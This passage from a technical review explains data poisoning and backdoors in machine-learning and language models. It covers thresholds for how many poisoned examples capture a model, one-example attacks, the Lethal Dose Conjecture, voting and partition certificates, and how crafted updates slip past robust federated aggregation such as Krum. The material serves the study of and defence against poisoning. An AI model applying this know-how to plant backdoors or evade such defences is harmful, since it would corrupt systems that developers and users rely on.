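When the trigger is a word that is either present or absent, s² is the share of clean examples that contain it. If s² is 0.01, only 1,000 of the 100,000 clean examples contain the trigger and counteract the 250 poisoned ones. The other 99,000 have no effect on w.

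If the attack succeeds once w reaches one half, the capture threshold is ns² + λ, rounded up:

| Share of clean examples with the trigger (s²) | 1,000 clean examples | 100,000 | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 11 | 20 | 1,010 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 1,010 | 100,010 |

In the middle row, the threshold rises only from 11 to 20 between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, so researchers testing only that range could easily mistake it for a constant. Extrapolating from that range would be misleading, because the threshold reaches 1,010 at ten million clean examples.

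The calculation also explains why the factor 1/n in the influence-function formula can mislead. That formula also divides by the curvature of the average loss, which along the trigger's direction is s² + λ/n. The predicted effect of the first poisoned example on w is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{s^2 + \lambda/n} = \frac{1}{n s^2 + \lambda}$$

If s² is zero, n cancels out, because doubling the clean data halves both the weight of each poisoned example in the average and the curvature that holds w in place.

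This cancellation requires λ to stay fixed. Many methods apply a fixed penalty to the average loss, which is the same as letting λ grow in proportion to n. If λ is 0.0001n, the threshold for an unused trigger is 10 with 100,000 clean examples and 1,000 with ten million, so the fraction matters again. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, derived a formula of this kind for kernel ridge regression, which can serve as a model of very wide neural networks. There, a tight cluster of m mislabelled examples changes the output at the trigger in proportion to

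$$\frac{m}{n\lambda + k m}$$

where k measures the similarity of the poisoned examples to one another. As long as m is small, doubling n roughly halves the effect.

### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a more general result for classifiers. They assume that the clean data leave at least one feature unused, that the trigger activates it, and that the learner picks a rule that fits every training example. Given enough clean data for good ordinary accuracy, the number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

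$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}\left(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here ε_adv is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, δ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and d is again the VC dimension. With d = 100, ε_adv = 10% and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 1,000 poisoned examples, multiplied by an unspecified constant. This number does not depend on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned fraction can be arbitrarily small.

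The formula gives a number of poisoned examples that is sufficient, though fewer may be enough. It can therefore explain why clean data don't help, but it doesn't predict how the threshold depends on model size. The sufficient number rises with the model's flexibility, through d, but Souly and colleagues did not observe that larger models needed more poison.

The attacker may not need to know which features are unused. If the data occupy few of the available dimensions, a random direction is likely to be almost unused, so it can serve as the trigger.

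Manoj and Blum define a model's memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that it can label arbitrarily while still following the correct rule on ordinary data. Some learning problems have no such capacity, so in their framework they cannot have a backdoor. Manoj and Blum also show that too much poison can make an attack detectable. If the trigger changes inputs only slightly, a linear classifier that must keep a safe distance between the classes can no longer fit all the data, so the developer can tell that something is wrong.

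### When one example is enough

An attacker can use one example with a strong trigger instead of many with a weak one. In the ridge calculation, suppose the only poisoned example contains the trigger at strength r. The model's output on that example is then r²/(r² + ns² + λ), so one example at a strength of about 16 produces the same output as 250 examples at a strength of 1. But with an unused trigger, w is only about 0.06, so the attacker must also use the trigger at a strength of about 16 at test time.

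Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single example can be enough for linear classifiers, linear regression and some neural networks. Their attacker picks a random direction and puts one example far out along it. For a linear classifier, the example's length must exceed

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

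R is the maximum length of a clean example, C is the weight of the training errors relative to the penalty, and τ is a limit on how closely any clean example lines up with the chosen direction. If the clean data have no component in that direction, τ is zero and a length above 1/√C is enough for any number n of clean examples. Otherwise the required length grows with the dataset, so a single poisoned example remains enough only if it is made longer. With τ = 0.01 and 50,000 clean examples, it must be more than 500 times as long as R.

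This attacker needs to know n, R, the training method and the range of the model's outputs, but does not need to see any clean examples. For linear regression, the attacker must also be able to query the poisoned model.

The theorem applies to wide neural networks that have no bias terms and use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. The weights must stay fairly close to their random starting values, and the attacker must know how sharply the output can change near the poisoned example. Without bias terms, multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by ten, so the attacker can outweigh an ordinary input by adding a large enough trigger.

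Much smaller poison worked in practice when Peinemann and colleagues tested seven datasets with about 1,000 to 50,000 training examples. On the classification tasks, a single poisoned example made the model give the attacker's label to every test input with the trigger, sometimes with a modest loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. On three of the seven datasets, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean one. One of the three was the image dataset CIFAR-10, though the trigger added to its test images was about four times that length.

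Peinemann and colleagues leave the question of whether the poison would escape a filter to future work. A simple limit on the size of training inputs would block the oversized examples that the proof requires. Text is also limited by its form, since a document consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and an attacker can't make one token a hundred times stronger. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that one web page could plant a backdoor in a language model.

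### Weak directions and overly strong triggers

A stronger training trigger isn't always better when the attacker can't strengthen the trigger at test time. A sticker on a road sign, for instance, can only be so large. If all m poisoned examples have a trigger of strength r, the ridge calculation gives

$$w = \frac{m r}{m r^2 + n s^2 + \lambda}$$

With m = 250, n = 100,000, λ = 10 and s² = 0.01, w is 0.20 at r = 1, rises to 0.25 at r = 2, and falls to 0.10 at r = 10. When the trigger is very strong during training, a small weight is enough to produce the attacker's output, but that weight has little effect if the trigger is weaker at test time.

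Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved that this rise and fall also occurs in high-dimensional data. They assume that the two classes follow bell curves, that the number of dimensions grows in step with the number of examples, and that the trigger is nearly unrelated to the difference between the classes. For squared loss, they also proved that the most effective trigger lies in the direction in which the data vary least, which corresponds to a small s² in the ridge calculation. Ordinary accuracy rises as the training trigger gets stronger, because fitting the poisoned examples then has less effect on how the model treats clean ones.

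The same three patterns appeared in a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned. Flynn and colleagues fixed the poisoned fraction and penalised the average loss, so their theory helps explain which triggers work best but does not show that a fixed number of poisoned examples stays sufficient as the data grow.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

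*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a separate limit for each prediction. Here n is the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to get that prediction right. The paper conjectures that, with a training set of N examples, no defence can guarantee the correct prediction against more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. It assumes that the attacker knows how the clean data are generated and can both insert and remove examples.

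The reasoning resembles that of Kearns and Li. Suppose the correct prediction differs between two possible worlds, but their data differ in only a share δ of examples. A learner needs about n = 1/δ clean examples before it is likely to see one that distinguishes the worlds. In a training set of N examples, an attacker can make data from one world look like data from the other by changing about δN examples, or N/n.

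Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for two toy problems at opposite extremes. In the first, called Bijection Uncovering, the learner can sort inputs into k groups and only has to learn which of k labels belongs to each group. Each group makes up 1/k of the data, so learning one group's label reliably takes on the order of k examples. An attacker can swap two labels throughout the data, which changes about 2N/k of the N training examples. A learner that gets its labels only from the data must then swap those two labels in its answers. With ten groups and 1,000 examples, the attacker has to relabel about 200.

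The second problem, Instance Memorization, has no pattern to learn. For example, a directory might list 1,000 people with unrelated phone numbers, and a training set might contain 10,000 entries drawn from it at random. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 entries before it is likely to see a given person's number. Only about ten of the 10,000 entries are for that person, so an attacker who changes those ten controls the answer. In both problems, the more clean data a prediction requires, the smaller the poisoned fraction that can corrupt it.

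The conjecture has also been proved for classes whose data follow bell curves, where a smaller gap between the two nearest classes raises n and lowers the amount of poisoned data that can be tolerated. The general conjecture remains unproved. If it holds, splitting the training data among voting models is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each model learns as efficiently as possible.

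### Facts that few documents mention

The conjecture suggests why a fixed number of poisoned documents might be enough to override a rarely mentioned fact. Wang and colleagues do not draw this inference themselves.

If c of N training documents give the date a bridge opened, and nothing else in the data reveals it, a learner would have to read about N/c documents to come across the date once. If n is about N/c, then the tolerable number of poisoned documents, about N/n, is about c, regardless of the size of the training set. With five such documents among a billion, n is about 200 million and the tolerable number is five, within a constant factor. Adding a billion documents on other subjects doubles both N and n, so the tolerable number stays the same. It would double only if the new documents gave the date as often as the old ones.

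Like ns² in the ridge calculation, c measures how much clean data bears on the question. For a trigger that only the attacker uses, c is zero, so the remaining resistance has to come from the penalty or what the model has learned about similar prompts without the trigger. A model could also work out the bridge's date from related facts, which would lower n and raise the tolerable dose.

Estimating n for a real prediction is hard, and Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that it is usually unknown. They add that the conjecture can overstate the threat from attackers who only insert examples and want to raise the overall error. In their tests on linear classifiers, adding 3% poison raised the error by less than 4 percentage points on two pairs of handwritten digits, but by over 30 points on a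 set of Enron emails.

In their theory, such differences come from three properties of the data. A dataset is safer if its classes lie far apart, if each class varies little, and if the rules for valid inputs keep poisoned examples small. Low variation helps the defender here because it leaves few borderline inputs for a shifted boundary to misclassify. Flynn and colleagues found that low variation helps the attacker because they were considering a different direction, that of the trigger, which works best where the clean data hardly vary.

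### What the simple models leave out

The ridge calculation assumes that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss. Language models usually make about one pass through their pretraining data and stop well before that. Suppose instead that each poisoned example closes 1% of the remaining gap between w and 1, and that clean examples leave w alone. After m poisoned examples,

$$w = 1 - 0.99^m$$

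This is 0.63 after 100 examples and 0.92 after 250, however many clean examples come in between. The 1% depends on the learning rate, which fits the finding that fine-tuning at a higher learning rate needed fewer poisoned examples.

In practice, w may shrink during training on clean examples, because many training methods use weight decay, which reduces every weight slightly at each step. The backdoor would fade more when more clean text separates the poisoned documents, so very large training sets might need more of them. The pretraining experiments don't rule out a slow rise in the number needed, since thresholds between 101 and 250 documents can differ by a factor of up to about 2.5.

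A language model also learns its own features, whereas the features of a linear model are fixed. A string that never appears in clean text still consists of tokens that do, so clean data may affect how the model represents the string even when s² seems to be zero. In the ridge calculation, clean data can only weaken a backdoor or have no effect, so the calculation can't reproduce the experiments in which clean data strengthened one.

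These theories do not predict the number 250 either. In the ridge calculation, the threshold for an unused trigger equals λ, and nobody knows which value of λ would correspond to a real training run. The calculation also uses a single weight, which cannot capture how hard the planted behaviour is to learn. Producing gibberish and issuing an exact terminal command would look the same in it, although the command took far more poison in experiments.

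## Does splitting the training data among voting models help?

A retrieval system can limit each passage's influence by reading passages separately and taking a vote. A developer can similarly limit the influence of each training example by training many models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote. A poisoned example then reaches only one model and can change only one vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used this method to give the first certificate against attackers who can insert or delete any training examples.

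### One example, one vote

The method first computes a hash of each example, a number that depends only on the example's content. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values. The remainder after dividing the hash by p determines which of p parts the example goes into. Assigning examples by their place in a list would not work, because inserting one at the top could move all the others to different parts.

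The developer then trains one model on each part, with the examples sorted and the random seed fixed, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. The p models vote on the class of each input, and ties go to whichever class comes first in a fixed order.

Inserting or deleting one example changes one part, and so at most one vote. If the winning class c has n_c votes, its win is certain to survive any r insertions and deletions with

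$$r \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The term in square brackets adds 1 if class c′ would win a tie, and the outer brackets mean rounding down.

If 50 models vote 30 to 12, with the other 8 votes scattered, nine poisoned examples can turn this into a 21–21 tie. The certificate is nine if the leader wins ties and eight if it doesn't. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the edit can move it to another part and so affect two models. The same vote is therefore safe against only four altered examples.

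As with votes over passages, the guarantee holds even if the data already contains poison. It also covers inputs with a backdoor trigger, because the developer computes the certificate separately for each input.

### Smaller parts, weaker models

With p models, the certificate cannot exceed p/2. Splitting the data into more parts raises that limit but leaves each model with less data. The table shows results from Levine and Feizi on handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. The last column gives the largest number of insertions and deletions at which at least half of the test images are still guaranteed the right label.

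| Images | Training examples | Parts | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | — |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

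Digits are easy enough to classify that a model trained on about 20 of them is right half the time, and 3,000 such models voting together do well. On CIFAR-10, the best result is nine examples, or 0.018% of the training set.

Splitting the training data reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. A single model was right 52.5% of the time, three voting models 35.9% and sixteen 18.3%.

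Training p models on separate parts of the data takes about as much computation as training one model of the same size on all of it, because each model processes only 1/p of the data. Wang and Feizi also made the models smaller as the number of parts grew, and total training time fell from 5.3 hours for one model to 2.9 hours for sixteen. Using the models takes longer, because all of them have to process every input. Classifying the 50,000 test images took 15 seconds with one model and two minutes with sixteen.

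### Getting more from the same data

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces Finite Aggregation, which improves the certificate by using each example several times. The method cuts the data into p × d small pieces and trains p × d models, each on d pieces. Each model still trains on 1/p of the data, and each example still reaches 1/p of the models.

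The gain comes from limiting which votes an attacker can change together. In the original method, every poisoned example can change the vote of a model that chose the right answer, which narrows the lead by two. A group of d models usually includes some that already vote for the attacker's class, and the attacker gains nothing from poisoning those. If every group in the 30–12 example had the same mix of votes as the whole, one poisoned example would narrow the lead by an average of 1 + 0.60 − 0.24 = 1.36 votes per model, and the certificate would rise from 9 to 13. The actual gain is smaller because real groups differ and the attacker can choose the ones that narrow the lead most. On CIFAR-10 with ten poisoned examples, the share of test images with a guaranteed right answer rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, using 1,600 models instead of 50.

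Splitting the data helps more when the models can learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the Lethal Dose Conjecture, added automatically altered copies of the training images. Their models then reached the same accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on traffic signs. This let them split the data into more parts, which doubled the number of poisoned examples the system could tolerate on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs.

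Trusted data that all the models share can help even more. If an attacker can change labels but not images, every model can first learn from all the images without their labels. Levine and Feizi split the CIFAR-10 labels into 1,000 parts of about 50 each, and the vote was still right 89% of the time. Half of the test images were safe against 392 changed labels. Fine-tuned language models have a similar advantage because they all start from the same pretrained model, but the certificate assumes that nobody poisoned the pretraining data.

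### Combining gradients robustly

Another approach trains only one model but limits the influence of each update. It comes from federated learning, in which participants called clients keep their own data and send a server only their proposed changes to the model. If the server averages these changes, a single client can shift the result by any amount.

*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes the usual replacements. The server can take the median or the trimmed mean of the proposals for each weight separately. Krum instead selects one client's entire update, the one closest to its neighbours. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, write it as

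$$\mathrm{Krum}(v_1,\dots,v_n) = v_i, \qquad i = \arg\min_{j} \sum_{l \in C_j} \lVert v_j - v_l \rVert$$

where C_j contains the n − t − 1 updates closest to v_j, and t is the number of bad clients the server prepares for. The geometric median of all the updates is a further option.

These rules assume that the attacker controls a minority of the clients and can't alter the others' batches. The proof for Krum requires fewer than n/2 − 1 bad clients out of n, and honest updates that all come from the same distribution (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso et al., 2025, *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*). Those conditions could hold for a group of hospitals with similar patients. But in pretraining, the developer shuffles text from the whole web, so a poisoned document can land in any batch. The developer could treat each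 document as a client, but a rule that ignores whatever only one document supports would probably also keep the model from learning rare facts.

A harmful update doesn't have to be an outlier either. Suppose the honest updates vary independently around their average, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d weights. The squared distance between two honest updates is about 2d. An attacker who knows the average could send an update that exceeds it by 0.2 in every weight. Its squared distance from an honest update is about 1.04d, so it is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, and Krum would tend to select it.

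The median only limits the damage in each round. If 10% of the updates have this shift, the median moves by about 0.14 standard deviations, according to the formula for its largest error. Over many rounds, the random variation in honest updates tends to cancel, while the attacker's push adds up. Clean data would counteract the push if it made ordinary predictions worse, but not if it affected only inputs with the trigger.

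Experiments give mixed results. In the benchmark *BackFed* (2025), neither the median nor the trimmed mean stopped backdoors that attackers planted over many rounds, because the poisoned updates differed only subtly from clean ones. Krum stopped these attacks but failed when attackers sent greatly enlarged updates in a single round, because those updates lay close to one another. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports better results with four clients. The backdoor worked 94.9% of the time with averaging, 49.8% with the median or trimmed mean, and 6.4% with Krum.

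### Voting on what a language model writes

Voting is easiest to apply to language models when the output is a choice from a short list. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) tested it on an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a small adapter (a set of added weights) for a 1-billion-weight model on each part.

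For half of the test requests, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a particular wrong tool. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On a single graphics processor, the time per request rose from 0.3 to 150 seconds, though using enough processors in parallel could bring it back down.

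This certificate concerns a specific wrong output, which can be harder to produce than an arbitrary wrong output. In the 30–12 vote, ten changed votes make the runner-up win outright, but an answer that starts with no votes needs sixteen.

Longer text is harder to certify. If the models vote on whole sentences, small differences in wording split the votes. If they vote one token at a time, every model must wait for the result before continuing, and one changed token can alter everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker tried token voting with 20 models trained on parts of a preference dataset. With simple voting, they could guarantee on average only about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine.

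Ruling out a known harmful answer was easier. Ghitu and Wicker checked each token of that answer as if the models had already written everything before it. The guarantee covered the first 20 to 25 tokens of the answer on average against one poisoned example, but only the first 8 or 9 against nine poisoned examples.

Voting worked much better in practice than the certificate guarantees. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than a certificate from 20 models can cover. Voting still lowered the attack success rate in all 24 comparisons, in the worst case from 48.9% to 5.7%. One possible reason is that every attack succeeded less than half the time on the undefended model, and a majority vote suppresses minority behaviour. It would not suppress an attack that captured most of the models. Ghitu and Wicker list backdoors with triggers as an open challenge.

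### Agreement between suppliers

The hash scatters one attacker's examples across many parts. If a developer buys data from several suppliers, it can make more sense to keep each supplier's data together. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, fine-tune one "teacher" model per supplier and let the teachers write new training answers together. In the simplest version, each candidate token v gets the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, rescaled so that the total is 1:

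$$\pi(v \mid c) \propto \min_i \pi_i(v \mid c)$$

Here c is the text so far and π_i is teacher i. A fresh model then learns from these answers, so users need to run only one model.

In one test, four teacher models learned to classify requests to a voice assistant, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. A related rule accepts a change from the base model only if all the teachers moved the same way. Even with three bad teachers, this rule kept bad advice to between 2.5% and 5.0% of the new model's medical answers. The new model classified 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model.

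If all the teachers must agree, a single good teacher can block a harmful behaviour, but a single teacher that hasn't learned a useful behaviour can block that too. When three of four teachers had learned to end their answers with a joke, none of the 128 test answers under the unanimity rule included one. Requiring only three teachers to agree restored the joke in 104 answers. But under that rule, bad medical answers rose from 1 in 80 with one bad teacher to 36 in 80 with three. The method also fails if one attacker poses as several data suppliers, and it has no certificate, meaning a proven limit on how much contamination it can withstand.

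Averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models takes less compute than voting but is less reliable as a defense. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), a backdoor's success rate fell from 91.7% with two averaged models to zero with seven. But *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) reports that merging can spread a backdoor to other tasks, where its average success rate rose from 55.6% to 69.6%.

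In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), sixteen participants repeatedly averaged their adapters with their neighbours', and one of them had planted a backdoor that made models refuse requests containing a trigger. The attacker's neighbours never trained on poisoned examples, yet their models refused 48% to 63% of these requests on average. When participants tested each adapter they received and voted on whether to reject it, the rate fell to at most 2.2%. This defence tests specifically for refusals and needs an honest majority among each participant's neighbours.

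### Guarantees compared with attacks

The certificate assumes that one poisoned example is enough to capture a model, which is usually too pessimistic. Wang and Feizi measured the difference on their photographs, using a backdoor with a large visible patch:

| Poisoned images | Success against one model | Success against sixteen voting models |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70% | 23% |
| 64 | 85% | 57% |
| 128 | 95% | 84% |

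A vote among sixteen models can guarantee an answer against at most eight poisoned images. The attack needed between 33 and 64 to succeed half the time, at least four times as many as the guarantee covers. Splitting the data still helped little here. It raised the number needed from at most 32 to at most 64 and reduced accuracy by about two thirds.

In fine-tuning, the guarantee can exceed the number of examples that captured an undivided model. Ghitu and Wicker's guarantee of 249 examples is well above the 50 to 90 with which Souly and colleagues made GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German, although the tasks and models differ. Splitting the data into small parts also brings the guarantee closer to the number of examples a real attack would need. Muhamed and colleagues got a backdoor to work 72% of the time with four well-chosen examples among 100 to 200 clean ones. If four were enough to capture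 a model trained on a part of 100 examples, an attacker who could direct them to the right parts would need about 1,000 to capture a majority of 500 models, or four times the guarantee.

The gap would probably be much wider in pretraining, for which no such certificate seems to exist. Suppose a developer trained 50 models on separate parts of the data, and capturing each one still took at least 101 poisoned documents, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Capturing a majority of 26 models would then take at least 2,626 documents, but the developer could guarantee safety against at most 25.

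A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would require splitting the training data into about 500 parts. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, which would leave 520 million per part. At their ratio of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with 26 million weights, less than a twentieth the size of the smallest model they tested.
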